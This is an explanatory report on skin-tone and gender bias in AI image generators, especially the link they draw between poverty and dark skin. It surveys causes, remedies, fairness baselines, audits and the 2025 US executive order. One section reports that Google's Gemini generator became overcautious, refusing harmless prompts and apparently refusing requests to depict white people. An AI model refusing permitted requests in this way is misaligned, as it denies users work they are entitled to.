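However, captions often include a person's gender, especially when it is unexpected. Gender appeared in the captions for 68 percent of the female mechanics but only 30 percent of the male ones, and it never appeared in the test prompts. Among the engineers whose captions left out gender, only 10 percent were women, the same share as in the generated pictures. Seshadri and colleagues repeated the comparison for all the occupations, using training captions increasingly similar to the prompts.

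| Captions compared with the output | Average amplification (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption naming the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't state gender | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions worded like the prompts that don't state gender | 4.35 |
| Captions used as the prompts themselves | 0.68 |

The last figure is so low partly because most captions stated the person's gender and the generator nearly always matched it. For captions that didn't state gender, amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that most of the apparent amplification came from the difference between captions and test prompts. Some remained unexplained, particularly for two of their four prompt wordings.

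This matters for choosing a remedy, but it doesn't change what users see. Someone who asks for "an engineer" still gets a woman one time in ten. The mismatch also occurs in real use, since users' prompts are often much less detailed than the training captions.

The same explanation may not work for poverty. If caption writers mention race mainly for people who aren't white, the training pictures captioned "poor" without mentioning race should show lighter-skinned people than the full set captioned "poor". A prompt for "a poor person" would then tend to produce lighter skin than that full set, which can't explain why the generated people are so dark. The reverse could happen if caption writers treat Black as the default race for the poor, writing "poor white family" but just "poor family" when the family is Black. Repeating Seshadri and colleagues' comparison for captions about poverty would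 show which is right.

One proposal is for developers to have software rewrite training captions to resemble real prompts, which could reduce the mismatch between the two. However, the software might copy people's captioning habits. In Fraser and Kiritchenko's tests, vision-language models often used words such as "African-American" in text about Black people but did not call white people white.

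### Filtering and rebalancing the data

Developers can change the data before training, but removing one kind of harmful picture can make another problem worse. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* reports that filters for sexual and violent pictures increased gender bias. A test model trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women for "a ceo", while one trained on filtered data drew almost only men. The filters reduced the frequency of "woman" in the captions by 14 percent and of "man" by 6 percent, possibly because the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often.

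OpenAI corrected this by giving some of the remaining pictures more weight in training. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered data, then calculated:

weight = P(unfiltered | picture) / P(filtered | picture)

If the classifier gave a picture an 80 percent chance of coming from the unfiltered data, the picture got a weight of 0.8/0.2 = 4, as if it appeared four times. Reweighting brought the changes in the frequency of "man" and "woman" down to about 1 percent, and the generated pictures looked much more like those from the unfiltered model. But it corrected only the bias that filtering had added, and the unfiltered model already drew too many male chief executives. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card*, OpenAI used narrower filters for its next generator, partly to reduce bias against drawing women.

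Removing the link with poverty would require a particular kind of balance. A developer could add pictures until half the people in the dataset had dark skin and still leave the link intact, if dark-skinned people made up 80 percent of the poor and 20 percent of the rich. To remove it, the shares must match:

P(dark skin | poor) = P(dark skin | rich)

Developers would therefore have to label both skin tone and apparent wealth in an enormous number of pictures. Software could do this, but a model that associates dark skin with poverty would reproduce that stereotype in the labels.

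### The encoder

An encoder can link poverty with dark skin before the generator produces an image. CLIP associates Black faces slightly more strongly with some words about low status. It also tends to treat white people as the default, though not consistently. Hausladen and colleagues tested whether photographs of white people matched "a photo of a person" better than "a photo of a white person". The general phrase was the better match for 51 and 54 percent of the white faces in two datasets but only 33 percent in a third. It was the better match much less often for other racial groups in two of the datasets.

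There is also some evidence that CLIP can lead a generator to change skin tone in a picture. Balestri describes work by Robert Wolfe and Aylin Caliskan in which a generator used CLIP to alter pictures of Black people to fit a prompt about being American, and lightened their skin. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because CLIP guided the changes, but it concerns nationality, not poverty.

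Other generators use encoders that learned from text. The Google researchers who built Imagen acknowledged, in a statement reprinted in *Into the LAIONs Den* (2023), that its text encoder had learned from uncurated web data and inherited the social biases of large language models. Such an encoder could associate poverty with a racial group without having been trained on photographs. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes an image generator that is part of GPT-4o and can draw on everything the model has learned, which connects language and pictures even more closely. That could help it avoid historical mistakes, but it could also bring stereotypes learned from text into the pictures.

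*Aligned but Stereotypical?* (Park, An and colleagues, 2025) compared four image generators that process prompts with a large language model and four that don't, using ten pictures for each of 1,024 prompts about people in various occupations. The generators with language models followed prompts more accurately, but the people they drew were further from equal shares by gender, age, ethnicity and appearance. The two groups also differed in other ways, so the comparison can't establish that the language model was the cause.

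These language models receive a system prompt, a hidden set of instructions for interpreting what the user types. When Park and colleagues removed it, the encoded prompts became less strongly associated with gender. They also converted the encoded prompts back into text and found that the text often included a gender the user hadn't mentioned. The demographic details in the text matched those in the pictures 64 percent of the time, which is not a high rate if most of the people were men anyway.

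The proposed remedy, FairPro, asks the language model to identify likely stereotypes in each prompt and write new instructions that vary whatever the user left open. For the prompt "a male art teacher", the teacher stays male but other features can vary. When prompts named only an occupation, FairPro reduced the average similarity between pictures from the generator SANA1.5 from 0.87 to 0.74, while removing the system prompt reduced it to 0.84. FairPro barely affected how well the generators followed detailed prompts. However, it depends on the language model detecting the stereotype, and a model might detect one about engineers more readily than one about low-income families.

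### Settings that favour typical pictures

As a generator removes noise from a picture, a setting called guidance controls how strongly the prompt affects the result. At each step, the generator estimates the noise once with the prompt and once without it, then exaggerates the difference:

estimate used = estimate without prompt + *w* × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

When *w* is 1, the generator uses its ordinary estimate for the prompt. Higher values usually make pictures fit the prompt better but look more alike. Their overall effect is roughly:

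P(picture | prompt) ∝ P(picture) × P(prompt | picture)^*w*

Raising the last term to a power can turn a mild association into a strong one. Suppose 30 percent of the people a generator would draw without a prompt have dark skin, and the word "poor" fits a dark-skinned person 1.5 times as well as a light-skinned one. With *w* at 1, about 39 percent of the people drawn as poor would have dark skin. With *w* at 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion, the formula gives 90 percent. Guidance could therefore explain how a modest skew in the training pictures becomes extreme in the output.

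Real generators follow this formula only loosely, and Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest that the effect is often much smaller. If guidance always exaggerated associations this much, using training captions as prompts should have produced far more than 2.05 points of amplification, even when the captions didn't mention gender. But those captions included many details, while "a poor person" gives the generator little else to exaggerate. Researchers could test the effect of guidance on this prompt by generating images from the same starting noise at several guidance settings. The experiments in *Who Defines Fairness?* all used a guidance setting of 7.5, so they can't show how much guidance contributed.

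Some remedies also act while the generator is removing noise. Fair Diffusion pushes the picture in a chosen direction, for example towards darker skin. *Who Defines Fairness?* compares it with other remedies by calculating how far each skin tone group's share, *p*, is from its target share, *q*:

alignment error = Σ (p − q)²

With three groups and equal targets, the error is 0 when the shares match the targets exactly and 0.67 when everyone is in one group. Fair Diffusion reduced the average error across 30 occupations from 0.129 to 0.086. For low-status jobs, however, it increased the error from 0.087 to 0.170. This happened because it pushed towards darker skin in pictures where dark skin was already common, so a remedy designed for pictures of doctors can make pictures of janitors more stereotypical.

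### Hidden rewriting of prompts

Many commercial systems rewrite a user's prompt before the generator receives it. For example, when a user types "a living room in Mexico", a language model adds colours, furniture and other details. Users usually can't turn this off, and the ordinary web versions often don't show them the new prompt. If the language model adds a stereotype, auditors who examine only the finished pictures would wrongly attribute it to the generator.

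Urman, Lichtenegger and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems*, built a set of test prompts called WORLDVIEW to examine the prompt revision stage separately. They wrote 280 English prompts about everyday subjects such as housing, work and politics, then made 31 more versions of each by adding a place and translating the prompt into a language spoken there. They submitted the resulting 8,960 prompts, in 15 languages, to DALL-E 3, Imagen 4 and GPT-Image-1.5.

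The researchers first measured how far the rewritten prompt for each place differed in meaning from the rewritten English prompt that specified no place. The United States differed least, followed by the United Kingdom. Finland and countries in the Middle East and North Africa were among those that differed most. Language may explain part of this, because the American prompts were in English, like the baseline, and most of the others had been translated.

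They also checked whether the rewriter used the same few words for a place whatever the subject. They averaged two figures:

flattening score = (share of added vocabulary distinctive to the place + share of prompts containing its ten most distinctive words) / 2

Swiss and Nordic prompts scored highest. Words such as "snow", "alpine" and "chalet" appeared in nearly all of them, even when the subject was unrelated to winter or mountains. The score doesn't measure how demeaning the added words are, so the researchers read them separately. Egyptian prompts got pyramids and pharaohs, Mexican prompts got sombreros and cactuses, and Saudi prompts got deserts and palms.

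Urman and colleagues tested whether rewriting prompts caused stereotypes in the pictures by giving original prompts and GPT-Image-1.5's rewritten versions to two open generators that don't rewrite prompts, SDXL Lightning and Flux 2 Dev. They kept the generator and its settings the same for both versions, so the wording of the prompt was the only planned difference. They used English prompts about the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and India.

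The rewritten prompts produced more stereotypical pictures. Kangaroos and the outback became distinctive of Australia, and pubs and cobblestones of the United Kingdom. The flattening score, calculated from descriptions of the pictures, rose from 0.75 to 0.86 for SDXL Lightning and from 0.85 to 0.98 for Flux. India was a partial exception because the generators drew bindis, dhotis and curry even from the original prompts, and the rewriter added marigolds and the Taj Mahal. Stereotypes about one place can therefore come from both the rewriter and the generator, and correcting only one would leave those introduced by the other.

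The experiment shows that rewriting can cause stereotypes, at least for these four countries. A smaller test with Switzerland, using its own languages, had a similar result. The experiment doesn't show how much rewriting contributes to the pictures people get from GPT-Image-1.5, whose generator may respond differently from the two open ones.

WORLDVIEW didn't measure skin tone or compare rich people with poor people, but researchers could use its method to do both. They would submit "an accountant from a low income family" and its high-income counterpart, collect the rewritten prompts, and generate images from the original and rewritten versions with a generator that doesn't rewrite prompts. If the low-income images showed darker skin than the high-income ones only when the prompts had been rewritten, the rewriter would be responsible. This test requires access to the rewritten prompts. Urman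 and colleagues had planned to include xAI's system but dropped it after the company stopped providing them.

### Asking for a chosen mix of people

Several developers and researchers have tried to set the mix of people in generated pictures directly, so that the word "poor" can't affect skin tone. In 2022, OpenAI added a technique to DALL-E 2 for prompts that described a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* reports that users were 12 times more likely to say that the pictures included people of diverse backgrounds after the change.

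That figure is hard to interpret without the percentages behind it, since rises from 1 to 12 percent and from 8 to 96 percent are both twelvefold. It also doesn't measure whether skin tone is linked to status. A generator could draw light-skinned executives and dark-skinned poor people, and users who looked at both would see a diverse set. When Fraser and colleagues tested DALL-E 2 a few months later, it still drew darker-skinned men for "poor".

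*Who Defines Fairness?* proposes setting an explicit target. The method, target-based prompting, has four steps.

1. The user chooses a standard, such as equal shares or the make-up of an occupation in a particular country.
2. A language model looks for suitable statistics and gives its sources and its confidence in them.
3. If it finds nothing reliable, the system gives equal shares to the six Fitzpatrick skin types, unless the user has chosen something else.
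4. The system writes a separate prompt for each group, such as "a doctor with dark skin", and divides the pictures between them according to the target.

The main tests used Realistic Vision, a version of Stable Diffusion, with 50 pictures per occupation before the change and 50 after. With equal shares as the target, the share of people in high-status jobs who had dark skin rose from under 2 percent to 30 percent. In low-status jobs, the share with the darkest skin type fell from 34 to 18 percent. The method also worked on three other generators.

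| Generator | Average error before | Average error after |
|---|---|---|
| Realistic Vision 5.1 | 0.129 | 0.030 |
| SDXL Turbo | 0.147 | 0.013 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 0.039 | 0.012 |
| DALL-E 2 | 0.029 | 0.007 |

Shares of 47, 30 and 23 percent would produce an error of roughly 0.030. DALL-E 2 started at about that level, perhaps because OpenAI's earlier change had already made its pictures of workers more varied.

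The method was also tested on the prompts "someone struggling financially" and "a person without stable housing". Before the change, the skin tones followed familiar stereotypes of poverty. Afterwards, the six skin types appeared in nearly equal shares. If a system also aimed for equal shares when depicting rich people, income would no longer predict skin tone in its pictures. The test does not show whether equal shares are the right target.

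This is the most direct evidence that a remedy can remove the link. But the method works only if the generator draws the skin tone in the prompt, and Bianchi and colleagues' prompt "white poor person" shows that some generators don't. The method also controls only the mix of skin tones. A dark-skinned person might still get worse housing or shabbier clothes than a light-skinned person with an otherwise identical prompt, and the skin tone measurements would miss it. *Who Defines Fairness?* acknowledges that adding a skin tone to the prompt could itself change the clothes, setting or expression, but doesn't test for this.

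### Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, Google launched an image generator in its Gemini chatbot, then stopped it from generating images of people about three weeks later. Users had received pictures of Black Nazi soldiers and Black Vikings, and the system appeared to refuse requests for images of white people, according to Gizmodo's *Google says it got it wrong over its AI imagery* (2024). Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* that critics including Elon Musk called the company "woke".

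Google's Prabhakar Raghavan explained the failure the next day in a blog post, *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better* (Raghavan, 2024). He wrote that the company had wanted a request for football players or someone walking a dog to produce a range of people, but its adjustments "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become too cautious and refused harmless prompts. Raghavan denied that Google had meant to stop it from drawing any particular group.

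The remedy failed because it varied people's race even when the prompt implicitly limited it. A prompt for a German soldier in 1943 doesn't name a race, but most users would expect the picture to fit the period. OpenAI's rule for DALL-E 2, which applied whenever a prompt specified neither race nor gender, could have caused the same mistake. To avoid it, a system has to infer what the prompt implies from general knowledge that also contains stereotypes, so a model that infers white skin from "Viking" might also infer dark skin from "poor".

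Gemini's apparent refusals to draw white people are a different failure. Users named a group and didn't get it, much as Bianchi and colleagues didn't when they asked for white poor people, but Gemini's problem came from a safeguard. Raghavan wrote that a user who asks for "a white veterinarian with a dog" should get exactly that. By this standard, adding variety is appropriate only when the user hasn't specified race.

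The episode doesn't show that every attempt to vary the people depicted is a mistake. Raghavan described Google's method only as "tuning", so outsiders can't tell whether it changed the prompt, the generator or both. Whatever Google changed afterwards, the newer Gemini generator that Balestri tested hardly varied race for neutral prompts.

### What developers measure

Developers could check for the poverty association before releasing a generator, using the same prompts that researchers use afterwards. OpenAI's published tests for DALL-E 2 examined how filtering changed the frequency of words such as "woman" and whether users thought the pictures looked diverse, but they did not compare the skin tones of people depicted as rich and poor.

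The system cards for newer generators describe extensive tests for prohibited content. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0*, published in April 2026, describes software that checks the user's request, any picture the user supplies and the finished picture. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5*, published in September 2026, describes an automated test that uses difficult prompts designed to produce pictures that break the company's rules, and counts how often the system instead produces a safe picture or blocks an unsafe one.

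A test that checks pictures one at a time against a set of rules can't detect the link between poverty and dark skin, because no single picture of a dark-skinned poor person breaks a rule. A developer would have to compare pictures from prompts that differ only in the wealth they describe. The comparison would need to cover the whole system, including any hidden rewriting of prompts, and the developer would have to repeat it whenever a component changed.

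Outside researchers can do some of this themselves, but once a company withdraws a generator, they can no longer test whether an earlier remedy worked. OpenAI scheduled DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 for retirement on 12 May 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*.

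## Which standard a model's images should be held to

When Maurya and colleagues asked OpenAI's GPT-5 Image mini for images of people from low-income families, about 40 percent of the faces had dark skin. Judging whether that figure is too high, too low or about right requires a baseline, meaning a distribution to compare it with. Some baselines come from statistics about real people, and others from a rule such as equal shares for every group. A standard can also reject fixed shares and instead require variety, a choice for the user, or a question to the user when the prompt leaves something open. People who prefer different standards can agree on the measurements and still disagree about whether a generator is biased.

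### Real proportions and who the poor are

The argument for matching images to real proportions is that pictures should not misinform. Someone who asks for a picture of a poor person usually wants a plausible one, and outsiders can check the results against public statistics. The same rule covers every group, so it is hard to accuse a developer of favouring anyone. But it is easy to pick the wrong statistic for poverty.

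The Congressional Research Service's *Poverty in the United States in 2025* (2026) puts the official US poverty rate at 10.2 percent, or 34.5 million people, the lowest since records began in 1959. It gives a poverty rate for each racial and ethnic group, but not each group's share of the poor. That share depends on the size of the group as well as its rate:

share of the poor = group's share of the population × group's poverty rate / overall poverty rate

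The Economic Policy Institute (2022) lists population shares from the 2020 census. For a thousand typical Americans, the two sets of figures give these estimates:

| Group | People per 1,000 | Poverty rate, 2025 | Poor people per 1,000 | Share of the poor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White, not Hispanic | 578 | 7.5% | 43.4 | 43% |
| Hispanic, any race | 187 | 13.9% | 26.0 | 26% |
| Black | 121 | 17.3% | 20.9 | 21% |
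| Asian | 61 | 7.7% | 4.7 | 5% |
| Two or more races | 41 | 11.5% | 4.7 | 5% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 7 | 16.7% | 1.2 | 1% |

The groups in the table contain 101 poor people per thousand, compared with 102 by the official rate, so the estimates should be close. They aren't exact, because the population figures are five years older than the poverty rates and the two sources treat Black Hispanic people differently. Direct counts for 2024 give similar shares. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Poverty in the United States* reports 35.9 million poor people that year. Of these, 14.6 million were white and not Hispanic, according to the UC Davis Center for Poverty and Inequality Research's *How do race and Hispanic origin relate to poverty?* (2025), and more than 8.4 million were Black, according to The Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *The Racial Gap in Poverty Rates in the United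 States Is Expanding*. Those are 41 and 23 percent of the total, each about two points from the estimate.

Black Americans are 2.3 times as likely to be poor as white Americans, but there are about twice as many poor white Americans as poor Black Americans. The stereotype comes from taking the first fact to mean that the typical poor person is Black. If the two groups were the same size, Black people would make up 70 percent of the Black and white poor (17.3 / 24.8), but in the table they make up about a third. About 83 percent of Black Americans are not poor.

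The UC Davis Center for Poverty and Inequality Research makes the opposite mistake. It says that poor non-Hispanic white people outnumber the poor of all other groups combined, but they make up 41 percent of the poor, which is less than half.

A generator can turn the true figures into the stereotype even if its training pictures are perfectly representative. Guidance, the setting that makes pictures fit their prompts, has roughly the effect of raising each group's poverty rate to a power, *w*, before multiplying by the group's size. With *w* at 1, Black people would make up a third of the Black and white poor, which is the correct share. They would make up 53 percent with *w* at 2, and 99 percent with *w* at 7.5, a common setting for Stable Diffusion. Real generators follow this formula only loosely.

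"Real proportions" also depend on how race and poverty are defined. Hispanic people can be of any race, but the table counts none of them as white. The New York State Community Action Association's *United States Poverty Report* (2025), which uses older data, counts white Hispanic people as white and puts the white share of poor people at about half. The government's supplemental poverty measure takes account of taxes, food aid and local housing costs, and about 16.7 million people are poor by that measure but not by the official one. The poverty rate for people aged 65 and over is 9.8 percent on the official measure and 15.4 percent on the supplemental one, so the choice of measure would affect how many old people a faithful generator drew in images of poor people.

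None of these statistics records skin tone, so any target for dark and light skin is partly a guess. Black people are about a fifth of the American poor, and an unknown share of the other groups also has dark skin. By this standard, GPT-5 Image mini's 40 percent might be too high and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's 16 percent too low. Gemini's clearest error is in its pictures of people from high-income families, since none of about 420 had skin darker than step 5 on the Monk scale. If only 1 percent of such people really had darker skin than that, a generator that matched reality would have had a 1.5 percent chance of drawing none (0.99⁴²⁰ ≈ 0.015).

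### The world's poor

All of this assumes the population of the United States, but a prompt for "a poor person" does not specify a country. The official American poverty line for someone living alone was about $16,330 in 2025, or $45 a day. That is more than ten times the World Bank's line for extreme poverty, $3 a day. The Bank estimates that most people below its line live in sub-Saharan Africa. If the standard were the world's extreme poor, Black people would make up more than half of the group instead of about a fifth, and many of the rest would be South Asians with brown skin. A generator that drew mostly dark-skinned poor people would be roughly accurate by that standard.

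This is the best defence of the early Stable Diffusion pictures, but it works only if the generator also uses the world as its baseline for other prompts. White people are a small minority of the world's population, yet they made up about 96 percent of the people in Balestri's test of two recent generators when the prompt didn't specify race. If a developer matched pictures of poor people to the world's poor and pictures of everyone else to Western populations, the pictures together would exaggerate the link between dark skin and poverty, even though each set had some statistical basis.

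Sometimes the purpose of a picture determines which population it should reflect. A food bank in Ohio and a charity working in several African countries could type the same prompt but need pictures of different people. The generator can't distinguish the two requests unless the prompt or the conversation makes clear who is asking.

### The Washington Post's test

In 2023, *Washington Post* reporters tested Stable Diffusion XL with prompts about work and welfare. According to KERO's *AI image tools could incentivize racism, stereotypes and biases*, a prompt for a productive person produced images of white men, while a prompt for a person receiving social services usually produced images of people with darker skin. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* quotes the reporters' conclusion that image tools tend to "spin up disturbing clichés".

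Food stamp data offer one baseline for the second prompt, but "social services" covers more than food stamps, and the survey data are unreliable. According to the Congressional Research Service, survey data accounted for about $42.1 billion of food stamps in 2025, while administrative records showed $95.8 billion, so a racial breakdown from such a survey could be well off if some groups under-report more than others. Brown-Iannuzzi and colleagues assumed that white, Black and Hispanic people receive welfare benefits in roughly equal proportions. On that basis, a set of images showing mostly darker-skinned people might slightly exaggerate their share of recipients, or not exaggerate it at all if many of the Hispanic recipients also had darker skin.

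The contrast between the two prompts is better evidence of a stereotype. No employment statistics would justify drawing productive people as white men. People can work and still need help. In the government's figures for 2025, 16.2 million of the 34.5 million poor people, or 47 percent, had a job or lived with a relative who did.

### Equal shares

A developer who gives every group an equal share of the images does not need statistics, so there is no country or poverty line to choose, and small groups still appear. If images of rich people and images of poor people each show all skin tones equally often, skin tone also no longer indicates wealth. Target-based prompting, described earlier, uses equal shares as its fallback.

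Showing each group equally often still requires someone to choose the groups, and that choice determines the result. With four groups (white, Black, Asian and Hispanic), a quarter of the poor people in the images would be Asian, about five times their real share of poor people in the United States. Splitting "Asian" into East Asian and South Asian would raise the combined share to two fifths. Dividing people by skin tone instead of race would change the mix again.

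Showing groups in equal shares also conceals inequality. A journalist illustrating an article about the racial gap in poverty might want pictures in which Black people appear more often among the poor than among the rich.

A developer could cut the link between race and wealth without giving each race an equal share of the images, by depicting both rich and poor people in the racial proportions of the whole population. About 12 percent of the poor people in images of Americans would then be Black, compared with 21 percent in reality. This understates the inequality, but by less than equal shares would overstate the proportion of poor people who are Asian.

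### Variety in the pictures a user sees

Most people see only a handful of a model's images and never learn how often each type of person appears in its output overall. A standard of variety applies to that handful and requires that the images not all show the same type of person.

When the real population is mixed, images that match its proportions will usually show variety too. If a generator drew four poor Americans at random in the proportions of the table, all four would belong to the same group only about 4 percent of the time. The two standards conflict when the population is less mixed. About 5 percent of American lawyers are Black, so if a generator matched that share, about 81 percent of its sets of four would include no Black lawyer (0.95⁴). To guarantee variety, the developer would have to choose the four people together instead of drawing each one independently, and Black lawyers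 would then appear more often than they do in life.

The advantage of variety as a standard is that images can meet it without implying anything about who is poor or who practises law. They only have to avoid suggesting that all such people look the same. But a varied set can still be skewed. A generator could put one light-skinned person in every set of four poor people and one dark-skinned person in every set of four rich ones. Each user would see some variety, but the images as a whole would still link dark skin with poverty.

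### The user's choice, and asking for it

Users know what a picture is for, and developers have no way of knowing. They may want realism for a documentary or an idealised town for a mural, and it seems presumptuous for a company to overrule them. Raghavan took this position on explicit requests after Google's trouble with Gemini. Target-based prompting extends it by also letting the user choose the baseline.

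Letting users choose who appears in an image works well for those who specify it. For everyone else, the developer has to choose a default by some other standard. User choice also depends on the generator following instructions. When Bianchi and colleagues asked early Stable Diffusion for "a white poor person", it gave most of the people dark skin. This is the one case in which the standards hardly disagree, because neither real proportions nor equal shares could justify overriding what the user specified.

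The last option is for the system to ask the user when a prompt doesn't give the person's skin tone. A short question would avoid a guess and remind the user that there is a choice to make. But as Hutchinson and colleagues pointed out, a prompt leaves nearly everything open, including details like the carpet, so the developer must decide which gaps deserve a question. A system that asked about skin tone for "a poor person" but not for "a person" would itself treat poverty as a racial matter. Asking every time would be tedious, and nobody would be there to answer when a program orders thousands of pictures overnight. Asking seems most useful when someone wants a single picture of one person, since the system can't solve the problem there by showing a mix of people.

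### An audit without a target

*A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, by researchers at the University of Virginia, measures how far a model's images depart from census figures. It leaves schools and other institutions to decide how much departure is acceptable.

Each of their prompts specifies a person's job ("a person who works as"), place of origin ("a person from") or surname ("a person with the last name"), and asks for a picture in the style of an identity photograph. None mentions race. The researchers chose jobs, places and surnames that are especially common among one racial group or another, and generated 45,000 pictures, 100 for each combination of prompt and generator. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled each person white, Black, Asian, Hispanic or other.

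In a sample of 300 pictures, two of the researchers agreed with each other slightly more than with Gemini (a kappa of 0.79, compared with an average of 0.72). Agreement on who looked Hispanic was much lower, at 0.46, and the label "Hispanic" doesn't describe a single appearance. The results for Hispanic people are the least reliable part of the audit, and some of the error carries over into the figures for white people.

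The researchers summarised each comparison as a total variation distance:

distance = ½ × Σ |share in the pictures − share in the census|

A distance of 0 means the two distributions are identical, and 1 means they don't overlap. A generator that drew white, Black, Asian and Hispanic people in equal shares would be at a distance of about 0.25 from the estimated racial mix of the American poor.

| | Flux Schnell | Imagen 4 Fast | Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo |
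|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance, all prompts | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Occupations | 0.33 | 0.31 | 0.42 |
| Places | 0.30 | 0.33 | 0.41 |
| Surnames | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| White people, compared with the census | Too many | Too many | Too few |
| Average L* of people labelled Black | 48.0 | 50.1 | 31.5 |

All three generators drew too few Black people by this baseline. Imagen 4 Fast did so on every prompt for which the census share was above 5 percent, and its gaps were largest for places and surnames with large Black populations, such as Baltimore. The generators did best with surnames closely tied to a national origin, such as Schmidt, Chen and Kim, for which the distance was below 0.1 in all three. They did worse with Charles, which has a relatively large share of Black bearers but no such obvious origin.

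Racial counts don't capture differences in skin tone. People labelled Black were more than 16 L* points darker in Stable Diffusion's pictures than in the other two generators' pictures, which is over two steps on the Monk scale by Cook and colleagues' conversion. Flux Schnell showed no significant link between earnings and skin tone among Black workers, but it generally drew Black people with lighter skin when the prompt named a job than when it named a place or a surname. Employment may therefore affect the skin tone it draws even if pay doesn't, but the audit couldn't test this because it had no prompts about unemployed people.

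The reason for not setting a target is partly legal. The US Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard in 2023, and the audit cites the Court's view that racial balancing is "patently unconstitutional". If a public body required AI companies to meet demographic quotas in their images, the companies could also object that the government was forcing them to express a message. The researchers contrast two recent cases about online platforms. In one, a court objected to a rule that made companies assess whether their content might harm children, while in the other, a court declined to block a rule that made platforms disclose how their algorithms work. Publishing measurements is closer to the disclosure in the second case, since measurements state facts about a product and require no opinion from its maker.

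American law has also long used neutral details to detect discrimination. Courts and agencies have considered how employers treat applicants with "ethnic" names, how lenders treat certain neighbourhoods, and whether a voting district's shape can be explained by anything other than dividing people by race. The researchers' use of surnames and places comes from this practice. They classify the finished pictures by race, but argue that sorting people to investigate bias differs from sorting them to hand out benefits. New York City, for example, requires annual bias audits of automated hiring tools.

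None of the cited cases concerns generated pictures, so the argument is a prediction about what courts would accept. The prediction is sensible for a school district that wants to compare products without risking a lawsuit.

The audit is less neutral than its legal argument suggests, because its scores measure distance from a chosen benchmark. Stable Diffusion looks worst in the table partly because it drew many Asian people, and the researchers acknowledge that its output is closer to the world's population. The distance also ignores which groups are over- or underrepresented. A generator that drew every poor American as white would score 0.57, better than the 0.79 for one that drew them all as Black, even though it would erase more than half of the country's poor. The researchers warn against relying on any single score for this sort of reason.

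### Whether an accurate picture can do harm

Some people think these questions are misguided because they believe an accurate picture can't be harmful. If Black Americans are poorer on average than white Americans, they argue, pictures that reflect this are simply accurate. In their view, anyone who dislikes it should object to the economy, and altering the pictures would only make the inequality easier to ignore. This is a strong objection to showing groups in equal shares, which can hide a serious problem. It is also a reason to distrust developers who adjust pictures without telling anyone.

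Accuracy is a weak defence of what generators produce, because it has to be judged across the whole set of pictures. Women make up about three in five American flight attendants and one in five software developers. In an example from Science News Explores, a generator drew all of the flight attendants as women and all of the developers as men. Any one of those pictures could show a real worker, but together they left out male flight attendants and female developers.

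Even a correct average can mislead. Suppose half of a country's poor people had an L* of 35 and half an L* of 65. A generator that gave every poor person an L* of 50 would match the average but depict nobody's actual skin tone. Audits that report only the mean would miss this.

A generator could also get every racial share right and still repeat one type within a group. In all three generators in the Virginia audit, pictures of people labelled Black resembled one another more than pictures of other racial groups did. The pattern also held for skin tone. Imagen 4 Fast's darkest faces had an average similarity of 0.41, compared with 0.18 for faces in the next band of lightness, though there were only 40 of the darkest. If the Black fifth of the poor all appeared as the same ragged man on a pavement, the racial shares would be correct, but the images would not reflect the 47 percent of poor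 people who have a worker in the family.

The hardest case is a generator whose images accurately reflect who works in a profession. The audit opens with a child who asks her school's AI system for a lawyer and sees a white man six times in a row. Black people make up 5 percent of lawyers, so even a fully accurate generator would show her no Black lawyer in six pictures about 74 percent of the time. The researchers argue that even accurate pictures can reinforce stereotypes and prolong past exclusion. The disagreement is partly about values, since one side holds that a true impression of the profession wrongs nobody and the other that a child should be able to picture herself in it. It is also partly about how such pictures affect viewers, which experiments can test.

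### The American order of July 2025

The US government has chosen accuracy as the standard, at least for the software it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to buy only large language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Executive Order on Preventing Woke AI In The Federal Government* (2025). The order describes diversity, equity and inclusion as a destructive ideology that can distort a model's output.

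Two of the examples in The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* involve altered or refused content similar to what Gemini was criticized for. One model "changed the race or sex of historical figures", including popes and Vikings, according to a passage quoted in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI* (2025). Another refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people while making them for other races. The order also states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market, so it limits what agencies can buy and does not ban anything from general sale.

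A good argument for the order is that officials who rely on a system need to know that its maker hasn't quietly changed the facts, because they can't correct for an adjustment they don't know about. David Sacks, who helped design the order, described its aim as a standard of "accuracy and truthfulness", according to Axios' *Trump signs executive order to bar "woke" AI from federal dollars* (2025).

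That standard is harder to apply to "a poor person" than to a pope. The historical record shows what popes looked like, but an unnamed poor person has no correct skin tone, and the right mix depends on the population. The order's neutrality rule also covers only judgements that developers encode intentionally. A generator that learned from its training pictures to link poverty with dark skin would not obviously break the rule, however inaccurate the results. A developer who deliberately corrected the link might attract more suspicion, even if the correction made the pictures represent poor Americans more accurately.

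The rule has an exception for judgements "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user", as Axios quotes it. A system that let users choose between census proportions and equal shares, and showed them which was in use, would seem to qualify. It is less clear that hidden prompt rewriting with the same effect would. The order applies to language models, so it might not cover a separate image generator, but many image systems now use a language model to rewrite prompts, which might bring them under it.

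## What such images do to the people who see them

Several experiments have tested whether generated pictures change what viewers think, but none tested the link between poverty and dark skin. Most showed people pictures of workers, or of Middle Eastern men and women, and measured beliefs about jobs, gender, beards and head coverings. These results are therefore only indirect evidence of how generated pictures of poor people affect viewers.

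### Estimates after a handful of pictures

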